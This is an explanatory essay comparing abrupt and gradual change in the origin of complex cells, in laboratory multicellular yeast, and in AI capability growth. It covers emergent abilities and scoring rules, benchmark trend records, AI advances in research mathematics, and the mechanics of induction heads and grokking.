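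Lu and colleagues otherwise extend the result without disputing it. Across 2,683 eukaryotic genomes, the number of exons (the pieces left after the cell removes the introns) climbs steeply from a gene length of about 1,500 letters and levels off near ten per gene. Their simulation splits a 1,500-letter coding sequence at random and rejects any split that leaves too short a piece. It matches the data best when the minimum is about 138 letters, and 1,500 letters have room for only ten pieces of that length. The levelling off therefore also depends on the ceiling on coding length.

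Muro and colleagues acknowledge that they reconstruct history from present-day species, "a sort of 'photo finish'", and that their model reduces evolution to a random walk and ignores the splitting of species. The first limitation is serious because they date each group by when its lineage separated from that of humans. Living bacteria therefore represent the earliest stage, although they have been evolving for exactly as long as humans have. The growth formula gives an average gene length of about 21,000 letters today, but the average is still below 1,500 in all bacteria and is three times the predicted figure in humans.

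Even if the model is right, the change it describes was slow. At the fitted rate, average gene length doubles about every 690 million years, so the non-coding share would take that long to rise from zero to a half. The kink that looks sharp on a graph against gene length is the start of a slow climb on a graph against time.

### Dating the parts of the cell

Kay, Spang and colleagues (2025), in *Dated gene duplications elucidate the evolutionary assembly of eukaryotes*, dated the duplications that produced many eukaryotic gene families to estimate when features of eukaryotic cells arose. If all the main groups of eukaryotes have both copies of a gene, the duplication happened before their last common ancestor. The copies then accumulated differences, and a molecular clock, which uses dated fossils to convert sequence differences into time, gives a rough date for the duplication. If one copy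 now does a job found only in eukaryotes, that job is probably no older than the duplication.

They dated 135 gene families and reconstructed this order of events:

| Event | Billions of years ago |
|---|---|
| Host lineage splits from its closest known archaeal relatives | 3.05–2.79 |
| Genes for the internal skeleton begin to duplicate | about 2.8 |
| Genes for transport between internal membranes begin to duplicate | about 2.8 |
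| Genes for digestive compartments begin to duplicate | about 2.4 |
| Mitochondrial genes begin to duplicate, a sign that the partnership was under way | about 2.2 |
| Last common ancestor of living eukaryotes | 1.80–1.67 |

The host lineage split from its archaeal relatives about 1.1 billion years before the last common ancestor of living eukaryotes. About 85% of the duplications of genes inherited from archaea happened before the host acquired the mitochondrion. Kay and colleagues conclude that the host already had a complex internal structure by then, though they cannot tell whether it could engulf prey.

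The method has weaknesses. The first date marks the split from the closest relatives that biologists have sampled, so finding a closer relative would shorten the interval. The ages of individual duplications depend partly on the ages assigned to the main branches of the tree. Other studies date the last common ancestor to between 2.39 and 0.95 billion years ago. Fossils give only a minimum age, and the oldest widely accepted eukaryote fossils are about 1.78 billion years old, according to Kay and colleagues. But the intervals between the main dates held up when the team changed the shape of the tree and the fossils used to calibrate it.

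Muro's threshold, at 2.6 billion years ago, falls within this timeline, but this is weak evidence that the two accounts agree, because the timeline spans more than a billion years, about a third of the time since the common ancestor, as they date it. The accounts also conflict on the mechanism. Muro and colleagues say that the non-coding phase became possible only after many mitochondrial genes had moved into the nucleus, yet Kay and colleagues date the mitochondrion some 400 million years later than the threshold.

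Other work also suggests that complex cells were assembled over a long time. Bernabeu, Manzano-Morales and colleagues (2026), in *Gene ancestries reveal diverse microbial associations during eukaryogenesis*, traced the proteins of the last common eukaryotic ancestor to their sources. They found that 4.0% came from the bacterial group that gave rise to the mitochondrion, and about 3.9% and 2.2% came from two other groups of bacteria. Giant viruses seem to have carried in another 3%. The genes probably arrived in several waves, some before the mitochondrion.

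*Dominant contribution of Asgard archaea to eukaryogenesis* attributes a much larger share to the archaeal host, and explains the other bacterial genes as isolated transfers. It also casts doubt on one method of ordering the waves, which dates a gene's arrival from the length of its branch in a family tree. Genes for the mitochondrion's energy machinery presumably arrived together, but their adjusted branch lengths differ more than a hundredfold. The sources of the genes, the order in which they arrived, and the number the ancestor had all remain in dispute. Bernabeu and colleagues count about 12,900 gene families if a family must occur in three main groups of eukaryotes, and 7,750 if it must occur in five.

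Commenting on the study by Bernabeu and colleagues, Muro accepted that the genes may have accumulated gradually but still thought the transition itself happened abruptly "at the genetic level". Ruiz-Trillo, another biologist, urged caution about the study's more ambitious conclusions.

### Missing intermediates

The absence of intermediate forms between prokaryotes and eukaryotes, which Muro and colleagues present as consistent with a phase transition, is equally consistent with gradual change followed by extinction of the intermediates. Crocodiles are the closest living relatives of birds, and no living animal is halfway between them. Feathers, wings and light bones would seem to have evolved together if we had no fossils. Dinosaur fossils show that they evolved at different times, over tens of millions of years.

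A similar gap would form in the eukaryotic lineage if it gained a new feature every 11 million years for 1.1 billion years and every side branch then died out. The surviving species would differ from their nearest living relatives by all hundred features. Fossils can fill such gaps for animals because bones preserve well, but a fossil cell rarely shows what was inside it.

The gap between prokaryotes and eukaryotes has already narrowed. In 2015 biologists described the Asgard archaea, the closest known relatives of the host cell that gave rise to eukaryotes, from DNA in deep-sea mud. These archaea have versions of proteins once thought unique to eukaryotes. The few that biologists have since grown in culture have skeletal filaments and long protrusions but are otherwise as small and simple as typical prokaryotes.

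A continuous phase transition doesn't predict missing intermediates. The non-coding share of genes rises from zero without a gap, and living species occupy the whole range from 0 to 98%.

### The Biological Big Bang

*The Biological Big Bang model for the major transitions in evolution* (Koonin, 2007) gives the strongest statement of the abrupt view. It describes the same pattern in the origins of protein shapes, viruses, the two types of prokaryotic cell, the main groups of bacteria and the main groups of eukaryotes. In each case, the principal types seem to appear abruptly, and the deepest branches of the family trees biologists draw are very short and differ from gene to gene.

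The usual explanation is that the groups separated quickly and that time has since erased much of the evidence. Koonin proposed that no tree had existed. In his model, evolution alternates between two phases:

1. In the fast phase, genetic material mixes freely through recombination, fusion and transfer between cells, so that there are no separate lineages to draw as branches.
2. By chance, some combination of genes turns out to be stable and efficient. It stops exchanging material so freely and founds a lineage, which then evolves slowly in a tree-like way.

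Koonin explicitly drew an analogy between the switch and a theory in cosmology in which universes form through a first-order transition, like bubbles of steam in heated water. In the paper's published reviews, William Martin argued that cosmology could not support the biological claims. Sergei Maslov noted that the burst of new animal types about 540 million years ago doesn't fit, since animals were unlikely to have swapped genes on a large scale. Leonid Mirny asked what starts and stops the fast phase. Koonin agreed that this needed a mathematical model, which the paper does not include.

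The rate of gene exchange would be a natural control parameter for such a model. Without one, the proposal can't pass the tests for a phase transition. It also conflicts with the account by Muro and colleagues, who describe a continuous transition.

Koonin said that a firm resolution of the deepest branches in the trees of bacteria, archaea or eukaryotes would count against the idea. The dates from Kay and colleagues partly support the idea, because the main groups of eukaryotes appeared within about 300 million years of their common ancestor. But that burst came after a billion years in which the complex cell took shape. In Koonin's 2007 account, the mitochondrion also triggered everything else, including the nucleus. *Dominant contribution of Asgard archaea to eukaryogenesis*, which he co-wrote, instead describes the mitochondrion as a relatively late arrival in a host that already had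 a skeleton and internal membranes.

### Multicellular yeast in the laboratory

Multicellularity is much easier to study than the origin of eukaryotes because it has evolved repeatedly. Biologists commonly count at least 25 separate origins, and experimenters can now produce new ones.

William Ratcliff, Michael Travisano and colleagues reported the best-known case in *Experimental evolution of multicellularity* (2012). They began with ten identical populations of single-celled baker's yeast in tubes of liquid. Each day they gave the cells a short time to sink and used only those at the bottom to start the next day's population. Clumps sink faster than single cells, so this favoured yeast that formed them. Within 60 daily transfers (a few hundred generations), branching, snowflake-like clusters had taken over in all ten populations.

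The clusters form because daughter cells stay attached to their mothers after division. The same group later found that disabling a single gene, *ACE2*, is enough to keep the cells attached. Because they form this way, all the cells in a cluster are close relatives, which West and colleagues say is the condition under which permanent multicellularity evolves. When a cluster becomes crowded, mechanical stress snaps off a branch, which grows into a new cluster. This gives the clusters a simple life cycle that nobody selected for directly.

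Ratcliff's group then ran the experiment for much longer, starting from yeast that already had the *ACE2* mutation. Bozdag and colleagues described the first 600 daily transfers, about 3,000 generations, in *De novo evolution of macroscopic multicellularity* (2023). Five of the 15 populations could not use oxygen, and all five evolved clusters visible to the naked eye. These clusters were about 20,000 times larger than their ancestor's and about 10,000 times tougher. Their size doubled every 42 days on average.

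Two physical changes account for most of this. First, the cells became longer, which left more space between them and let a cluster grow larger before crowding broke it. Then the branches began to grow around one another. In the ancestor, one broken bond releases a branch, but a tangled branch stays in place even after its bond breaks. The populations that used oxygen stayed microscopic because the inner cells lose their oxygen supply as a cluster grows.

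An abrupt genetic change also occurred in the same experiment. Tong and colleagues reported in *Genome duplication in a long-term multicellularity evolution experiment* (2025) that yeast with a doubled genome arose within the first 50 days and persisted for the next 950. The doubling made the cells larger and longer, which made the clusters larger.

These results show that the first step to multicellularity can be quick when selection favours larger size. They are weaker evidence of how often that step happens in nature, where no experimenter discards the cells that sink slowly. Yeast may also have become multicellular more easily because its distant ancestors were multicellular fungi. Even large snowflake clusters have nothing like the specialised tissues of an animal.

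Genomes show no sharp boundary at the origin of multicellularity either. *Nonextensive Statistical Signatures of the Bilaterian Transition in Proteome Length Distributions* (2026) calculated an index of the spread of protein lengths in 22 organisms. The index is below 1 in a multicellular fungus, a plant and a sponge, close to 1 in a sea anemone, and higher in insects and vertebrates. It changes gradually along the animal tree, with no jump where multicellular bodies first appear, but its biological meaning is unclear and the sample is small.

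### Fast steps and slow steps

| Change | Time taken | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Single yeast cells to clusters | Under 60 days, a few hundred generations | Laboratory |
| Microscopic to visible clusters | 600 days, about 3,000 generations | Laboratory |
| Assembly of the eukaryotic cell | About 1.1 billion years | Gene dates from Kay and colleagues |
| Divergence of the main eukaryotic groups | About 300 million years | The same gene dates |
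| Non-coding share of genes from zero to half | About 690 million years | Growth rate fitted by Muro and colleagues |
| First multicellular eukaryotes to animals | About 1 billion years | Fossils |

The last row starts early. Kay and colleagues cite an apparently multicellular fossil from northern China, *Qingshania*, that is about 1.63 billion years old. If it was multicellular, cells were living in attached groups within 200 million years of the last common ancestor of eukaryotes. Animals appeared about a billion years later. Multicellularity began quickly in the laboratory and, by this evidence, in nature, but complex bodies took much longer to evolve.

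The first Asgard archaeon grown in culture divides every two to three weeks. If the eukaryotic host lineage divided as slowly, 1.1 billion years would be about 20 billion generations, millions of times as many as the yeast needed to form visible clusters. The yeast needed one mutation to start forming clusters, and each later increase in size gave an immediate advantage. The eukaryotic cell needed many new gene families, a partner from another branch of life, and changes that made the two partners depend on each other. Individual events, such as a gene duplication or the entry of the bacterium, may have taken a single generation, but the dated genes indicate that the whole sequence took about a billion years.

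## Do AI abilities appear suddenly as models grow?

Some abilities do appear suddenly, but much of the suddenness that researchers reported in 2022 came from how they scored their tests. Developers can train models of several sizes and give them all the same test, whereas biologists can't run a similar experiment on the first complex cells. But large models are so expensive that developers usually train only one at each of a few widely spaced sizes.

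### Addition at three sizes

In 2020 OpenAI trained its language model GPT-3 in sizes up to 175 billion parameters, without setting out to teach it arithmetic. Testers showed the model a few solved problems followed by a new one and let it continue the text, a method called few-shot prompting. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, reports that the full model got 80.2% of three-digit additions right. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) gives a score of 8% for the next largest model, with 13 billion parameters, and under 1% for models below 6 billion.

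Language models' overall loss falls smoothly as they grow, even when a particular skill improves suddenly. *Predictability and Surprise* compares this to the weather, where a seasonal average is much easier to predict than any single day.

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected dozens of such cases and gave them a name. An ability is emergent, on their definition, if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They concluded that nobody could have predicted these abilities by extrapolating from smaller models, and that further scaling might bring more of them. A few of their examples:

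| Ability | Model | Parameters at which it appeared | Training compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a comment is toxic | Gopher | 7.1 billion | 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> |
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> |
| Doing better on word problems by writing out the steps | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| Beating guesswork on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
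| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> |

The last row illustrates why people took the idea seriously. GPT-3 did no better than chance on this task at any size, and its developers suggested that the network's design might be to blame. Google's PaLM later beat chance with much the same design and about eight times the compute.

Wei and colleagues stress that better training data or a different model design can move the threshold at which an ability appears. They also call the pattern a phase transition, but their graphs can't show one because model scale serves as both the control parameter and the system size.

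### What the scoring rule does

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo countered that the models improve smoothly and that the way they are scored makes the improvement look abrupt.

Suppose an answer has ten tokens (the pieces of text a model writes one at a time) and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If each token is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, the whole answer is right with probability *p*<sup>10</sup>.

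| Chance that each token is right | Average number right out of ten | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 8 | 11% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 60% |

The middle column rises steadily, while the last column looks like an ability that appears suddenly. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that real tokens are not independent, but they found that accuracy still falls roughly geometrically as answers get longer.

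They also give a formula for how *p* changes with the number of parameters, *N*. If the loss per token falls as a power of *N*, then the accuracy on answers of *L* tokens is

accuracy ≈ exp(−*L*(*N*/*c*)<sup>α</sup>),

where *c* is a positive constant and α a negative one. The formula fits the GPT-3 addition scores well. The negative logarithm of accuracy is 2.53 at 8% and 0.22 at 80%, so it fell 11-fold while the number of parameters rose 13-fold. Extending the same curve back to 6 billion parameters gives an accuracy of about 0.6%, in line with the reported "less than 1%". A smooth curve can therefore produce all three numbers without any threshold. This is only a weak test, because two of the numbers fix the curve and the third is just an upper limit.

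The scoring rule explains only part of the rise. If we treat each sum as three digits that must all be right, scores of 1%, 8% and 80% correspond to 22%, 43% and 93% accuracy per digit. Guessing would get 10% of digits right, so accuracy per digit still rose from not far above guessing to nearly perfect.

Multiple-choice tests can also create a jump, because the usual score counts an answer as right if the model gives the correct option the highest probability. With two options, a model that raises the correct option's probability from 49% to 51% on every question goes from a score of zero to a perfect score. A small test can hide weak ability too. A model with a true accuracy of 0.1% will get every question wrong on a 200-question test about four times in five.

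Schaeffer and colleagues checked these ideas in several ways:

- They rescored the GPT-3 family's answers to four-digit additions and two-digit multiplications by the number of tokens that would have to change to make each answer right. The improvement then looked smooth.
- They generated more test questions, and even the smallest models turned out to do better than chance.
- They looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks contributed by many researchers. Over 92% of the emergent abilities that others had reported there came from two of its 39 scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice.
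- Google's LaMDA models showed jumps on some BIG-Bench tasks under multiple-choice scoring. The jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which depends on the probability that a model gives to the right option.
- They produced apparent jumps in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a harsh enough score.

The GPT-3 evidence is weaker than it looks, because the public could use only four sizes of the model. The largest had 175 billion parameters and the next largest 6.7 billion, and most of the improvement happened in that 26-fold gap. We can't tell from four points that far apart whether the rise was smooth or sudden.

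### What survives a smoother score

In *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) object that counting wrong tokens is a poor measure of arithmetic. For example, 4237 + 5487 is 9724, and a model that answers 2724 has only one token wrong but is off by 7,000. They also point out that Schaeffer and colleagues drew one of their graphs with a logarithmic vertical axis, which makes a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% look modest.

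Jason Wei, the lead author of the 2022 paper, made a more basic objection in a blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. He argued that someone who asks a chatbot for 15 + 23 wants 38, and an answer of 37 is of no use. This seems right if the aim is to predict what AI systems will be able to do. A program with one wrong line may not run at all, so the sharp column in the ten-token table describes its usefulness better than the smooth one. Schaeffer and colleagues are still right about how the models learn.

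Wei also doubted that the smooth measures helped much with prediction. Researchers could forecast the loss of GPT-4 from models trained with a thousandth of its compute, but could not forecast some abilities from models with half the compute. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, made a similar point in Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, saying that Schaeffer and colleagues had not explained how to predict which scores would leap, or when.

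Some jumps also remain under smooth scores. In Wei's data, the loss itself has a large kink on one task, converting phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling. Berti and colleagues describe two later experiments:

- Du and colleagues trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested them repeatedly during training. Scores on exam questions and school mathematics stayed near guessing until a model's overall loss fell below a certain value, then rose quickly. On the exam questions this also happened under the Brier score. The critical loss was much the same whatever the size of the model.
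- Gu and colleagues mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text. When the biographies made up too small a share, the model memorised essentially none of them, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. Above a critical share it learned them, and the change showed up in the loss as well as in the test scores.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) also reports sudden jumps in Pythia, a family of openly released models. Even the probability of the correct token, which is a smooth measure, rose sharply both during training and from one model size to the next.

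Sun and Wang, whose study Berti and colleagues also summarise, found evidence against sudden jumps. They analysed 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 on six harder ones, and none of the twelve benchmarks showed a sharp transition with size. Scores rose continuously but unevenly, and on some benchmarks they fell again among the largest models. However, the models came from many developers, who used different data and methods. If each model family jumped at a different size, the average over all of them would still be smooth.

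### Identical models that succeed or fail

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) showed in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that an average can hide jumps even among models of the same size trained on the same data. They trained small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At each network size, they trained 200 copies that differed only in the random seed, which sets the network's starting values and the order of its training examples.

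At many sizes, the copies split into two groups, one that could handle the longer sums and one that mostly could not. As the networks grew, the most common score jumped at a particular size, but the share of copies that succeeded and the average score of those copies rose gradually. The split remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with a smooth measure based on loss, so the scoring rule did not cause it.

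This matters because developers usually train one model per size. Suppose that the chance of success rises steadily over five successive sizes, from 10% to 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. A developer who trains one model at each size has a 57% chance of seeing a single clean jump, where every model below some size fails and every larger one succeeds. The jump could fall between any two neighbouring sizes, and two developers would often see it in different places. Most of the other developers would see the ability appear, vanish and come back as size increased.

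Training a large language model 80 times from scratch would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues used a shortcut. They took two of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and reset some of the final layers to random values. They then continued training on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions, with 80 different resets for each mixture. In the smaller model the results were:

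| Share of exam questions in the training text | Scores of the 80 copies |
|---|---|
| 5% | Most near zero, because they did not answer in the required format |
| 10% | Split between near zero and 25% or more (guessing gives 25%) |
| Over 20% | All around 25% or above |

At 10%, every copy of the larger model did about as well as guessing or better. This design comes closer than most to meeting the third test for a phase transition, because researchers can vary the share of exam questions separately from model size. The larger model changed at a smaller share, but two sizes are too few to show whether it also changed more sharply.

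Zhao and colleagues think there is still a minimum size for each ability. In the addition task, some copies of the network began to succeed once it had three layers or two attention heads per layer (units that let the network look back at earlier text), well before most copies did. They describe this onset as abrupt, but it could hardly have been gradual, because layers and heads can only be added whole.

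The random programs in the BFF soups behaved similarly: replicators took over in some runs and not in others under identical rules. The Pythia study found that chance also affects when an ability appears during training. Nobody knows how far this applies to the largest models, because testing it would mean training one 80 times, which no developer is going to do.

### Has progress at the frontier been smooth?

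The best systems change in many ways besides size, so the record from year to year is about jumps over time and not jumps with scale. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, on which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI gives these scores for some of the models that set records:

| Model | Released | Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 |
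| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 137 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 143 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162 |

The trend steepened once, in September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Since then the record has risen by about 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without such reasoning. Both rates have been nearly constant. Each score has a margin of error of about three points either way, so small differences between neighbouring models mean little.

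Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined the bend more carefully, using the index and three other measures. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each record and checked how well each curve predicted the later part. On three of the four measures, two straight lines did best, with a one-off jump for reasoning models followed by a trend two to three times as steep. Several curves that bend steadily upwards did nearly as well, so we can't tell from the data whether progress is still accelerating.

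The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI had only about a year of scores from before the reasoning models.

The bend also has more than one cause. At about the same time, developers began using much more reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful answers) and letting models do more computation for each answer. Someone who knew only the size of each new model would not have predicted the bend.

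Another widely used measure comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task the model is predicted to complete half the time, where length is the time a human expert needs. The tasks are mostly in software. METR (2026) found that the horizon doubled every 196 days between 2019 and 2025, or about 3.6-fold growth a year. The trend is nearly a straight line on a logarithmic axis.

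The horizon appears to have grown faster than that line since then. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. At 196 days per doubling, the record would have reached 16 hours in early 2027. But in May 2026 METR added a result for Claude Mythos Preview, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because its set of tasks is too easy.

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits two S-curves to the same record, one for the underlying models and one for reasoning. In this fit, the first curve began to flatten just after the first reasoning model came out, and reasoning has driven most of the gains since. The forecast matches METR's until about July 2026 and then levels off, unless another breakthrough as large as reasoning comes along. METR argues that the early part of an S-curve looks just like an exponential, so tiny differences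 in the data can greatly change the ceiling that this kind of fit predicts. AI systems' results in mathematics in autumn 2026 also make a plateau from July look unlikely.

The measurements leave a lot of room for argument. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) audited the records that forecasters use and found that few models have both a known amount of training compute and a full set of scores, that revised benchmarks do not always keep the same scale, and that many data points come from a handful of sources. METR had measured human completion times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest.

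### Research mathematics

In mathematics, steady gains can lead to a sudden run of results. Epoch AI found a jump and then a faster trend on measures including an index of mathematical ability, which covers competition problems and FrontierMath, a set of problems ranging up to research level. While scores on such tests were climbing, no AI system was settling famous open questions.

In November 2026 AI systems helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. The same month Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, which had been an open problem since the late 1970s and is an algebraic relative of P versus NP. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described both proofs on his blog.

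A count of solved open problems is an even harsher score than exact match. A proof gets no credit until it is complete, and a problem counts as open only because mathematicians have failed to solve it. An AI system slightly weaker than those mathematicians would usually add nothing to the count, however fast it was improving.

Epoch AI's index rests on a formula that shows how this could happen. It estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty *b* for each question, and the chance of a correct answer is

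1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*a*(θ − *b*)</sup>),

where *a* measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. With *a* = 1, a model 4 units below a problem's difficulty solves it 2% of the time. At 2 units below, the chance is 12%. It is 50% when ability and difficulty are equal, and 88% at 2 units above. If many open problems have similar difficulty, a model whose ability rises at a constant rate will solve almost none of them for a long time and then a great many at once. If their difficulties are spread widely, the solutions will arrive in a trickle. P versus NP was still open in early December 2026, so the difficulties are spread out to some extent.

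In an essay of 13 November 2026, "The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development", the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote that he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, largely because of the speed of progress in mathematics. Earlier in the year he had expected superintelligence to be at least most of a decade away.

Whether the pattern carries over depends on how much AI research resembles mathematics. Epoch AI notes that progress sped up mostly on measures of programming and mathematics, which suit reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers. Many ideas in AI research can't be checked line by line like a proof and can be judged only by running an expensive experiment. WeirdML V2, the one measure on which progress did not speed up, consists of unusual machine-learning problems. This is weak evidence against Patel's extrapolation,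 though the test's tight limits on attempts and tools may explain the result.

### How often technologies have jumped

The history of other technologies gives a rough idea of how often to expect a jump. *Discontinuous progress in history*, a 2020 survey by the research group AI Impacts, covers 37 trends, such as the size of ships, the length of bridges and the speed of messages across the Atlantic. AI Impacts extended each trend from its earlier record and, when a new invention beat the trend, measured the gap in years of progress at the old rate.

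Researchers studied 37 trends and found ten events that were each clearly equal to more than a century of progress at the earlier rate. These included the first transatlantic telegraph cables, the first nonstop flight across the Atlantic, nuclear weapons and a high-temperature superconductor discovered in 1987. This count overstates how common such jumps are, because the researchers looked for technologies that people thought had jumped.

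Their results also depend heavily on what they measured. Nuclear weapons were thousands of years ahead of the trend in energy released per kilogram of explosive, but the researchers found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar.

The arrival of reasoning models was a very small jump by this standard. In December 2024, o1 scored 143 on Epoch AI's index, and the best new model without reasoning scored 135. At 6 points a year, that gap equals about 15 months of progress. The comparison is weak because this trend was less than two years old, while most of AI Impacts' trends went back decades or centuries. Open mathematical problems have no earlier trend to extend, because AI systems had solved hardly any of the famous ones.

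## What happens inside a network when an ability appears?

Researchers have sometimes found the parts of a language model that change when it gains an ability. For example, a model's ability to continue a pattern from earlier in a text depends largely on two small components that form together early in training, one of which uses the other's output. In some small networks, the parts that perform a skill develop steadily long before test scores improve. It is much less clear whether any of these changes is a phase transition, because few researchers have checked whether they become more abrupt in larger networks.

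### Attention and induction heads

Nearly all large language models are transformers, networks that process text through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a list of numbers that represents what the network has computed about it so far. Attention heads move information between tokens. For each token, a head assigns weights to that token and all earlier ones, and copies information from them in proportion to those weights. Each weight depends on how well a "query" computed from the current token matches a "key" computed from the token being weighted. The full grid of weights is the head's attention pattern.

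An induction head completes repeated sequences. Suppose a text contains the name "Dursleys", which the model reads as the tokens "D", "urs" and "leys", and the model has just reached "urs" for the second time. Two heads in successive layers predict what follows:

1. A previous-token head copies into each position some information about the token just before it. The first "leys" now carries a record that "urs" preceded it.
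2. The induction head, in a later layer, uses the current "urs" as its query. The best match is the position whose record contains "urs", which is the first "leys". The head copies that token and so raises the probability that "leys" comes next.

This works for any pair of tokens, including random ones that never appeared together in training. An ordinary one-layer network can't do it, because the second head needs the output of the first.

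Olsson, Elhage and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). To measure how much a model gains from earlier text, they compared its loss on the 500th token of a passage with its loss on the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this gain rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, then stayed there. A gain of 0.4 means the model typically gives the correct 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gives the correct 50th.

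Induction heads formed in the same window. The change was big enough to cause a visible bump in the overall loss, whereas learning a skill such as arithmetic would not be. On the opening of the first Harry Potter book, the models became better at completing "The Dursleys" but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

Two experiments suggest that induction heads caused the gain. Olsson and colleagues changed the design so that a single head could match on the previous token, which makes the first step unnecessary. One-layer models then showed the gain too, and deeper models showed it earlier. Removing the induction heads from small trained models eliminated most of the gain. For the large models, the evidence is mainly that the heads and the gain appear together, which is fairly weak evidence with only about 15 snapshots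 per model. Both could also result from something more general, such as the network learning to combine its layers.

The training time a model needs to form an induction head depends on how much text it has to search. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found that in a simplified transformer this time grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the time. They also found that three quantities, out of all the network's parameters, account for the head's formation. This is a good example of emergence in the scientific sense, because a much shorter description predicts what the full network will do.

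### Transplanting attention patterns

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* looked for similar changes behind four simple abilities in the Pythia models, including copying a sequence and working out who receives something in a sentence that names two people. The models came in five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten copies of each size that differed only in their random seed. All ten copies of each of the two largest sizes, 160 and 410 million, learned to repeat a sequence, but some of the smaller copies never did. Copies of the same size learned it at widely different times, though larger models learned it earlier on average.

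The team then tested whether attention patterns were responsible:

1. Find the first saved version of a model that gets a prompt right, and the version saved just before it, usually 1,000 training steps earlier.
2. Run the prompt through the later version and record each head's attention pattern.
3. Run the prompt through the earlier version, but replace one head's pattern with the recorded one. Note how much the probability of the right answer rises, and repeat for every head.
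4. Replace the patterns of the 16 most helpful heads together.

The last step brought out most of the later version's ability in the earlier one. Nothing else had changed, so the earlier version could already use the right information once its heads gave weight to the right tokens, but it could not find those tokens itself. Single heads achieved much less than the group. In the copying task, for example, the model needs both a previous-token pattern and a copying pattern.

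This is stronger evidence of causation than a coincidence in timing, but it has limits. In a copying task, a pattern that points to the right token gives much of the answer. The team also chose the 16 heads by their effect on the same prompt. When they compared different copying prompts in the 410-million-parameter model, the sets of helpful heads overlapped by 23% on average, against about 5% for random sets. The prompts also started to work at different times, so the ability to copy did not appear all at once.

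To find out why some patterns take so long to learn, the team trained small transformers on artificial tasks with known correct patterns. In one task, each new cell in a grid depends on three neighbouring cells in the previous row. The models learned it easily when rows were short, but made no progress in 10,000 steps when rows had 512 cells. When the team nudged the attention heads towards the correct pattern, the delay shrank to about 100 steps at every row length.

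Adding heads also helped, probably because each head gives the model a separate chance to find the pattern. If so, a larger model learns earlier for much the same reason that a replicator appears sooner in a larger soup of random programs. However, the Pythia models in this study are tiny by current standards, and the abilities are elementary.

### Grokking

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, discovered a different kind of delay in small networks that learn made-up arithmetic. A typical task is addition on a clock with *p* hours, so that 60 + 50 = 13 when *p* is 97. The network trains on part of the *p* × *p* table of sums, and the researchers test it on the rest. It can memorise the training sums quickly while still guessing on the others, then much later reach a perfect score on those too. This late improvement, called grokking, takes longer when the network trains on less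 of the table.

In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how one such network added on a 113-hour clock. It had learned to turn each number into rotations around a circle, add the rotations and read off the result. The rotations used only a few frequencies, so the researchers could track the method's progress by measuring how well the network did with only those frequencies, and how much worse it did on the training sums without them. By both measures, the rotation method grew steadily over thousands of passes through the data, while the test score barely moved.

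The rotation method formed gradually, but the test score stayed low because the memorised answers still interfered with the output. Training included weight decay, which constantly shrinks the parameters and so favours solutions that work with small ones. Once the rotation method could solve the task, weight decay gradually removed the memorised answers, and the test score rose sharply.

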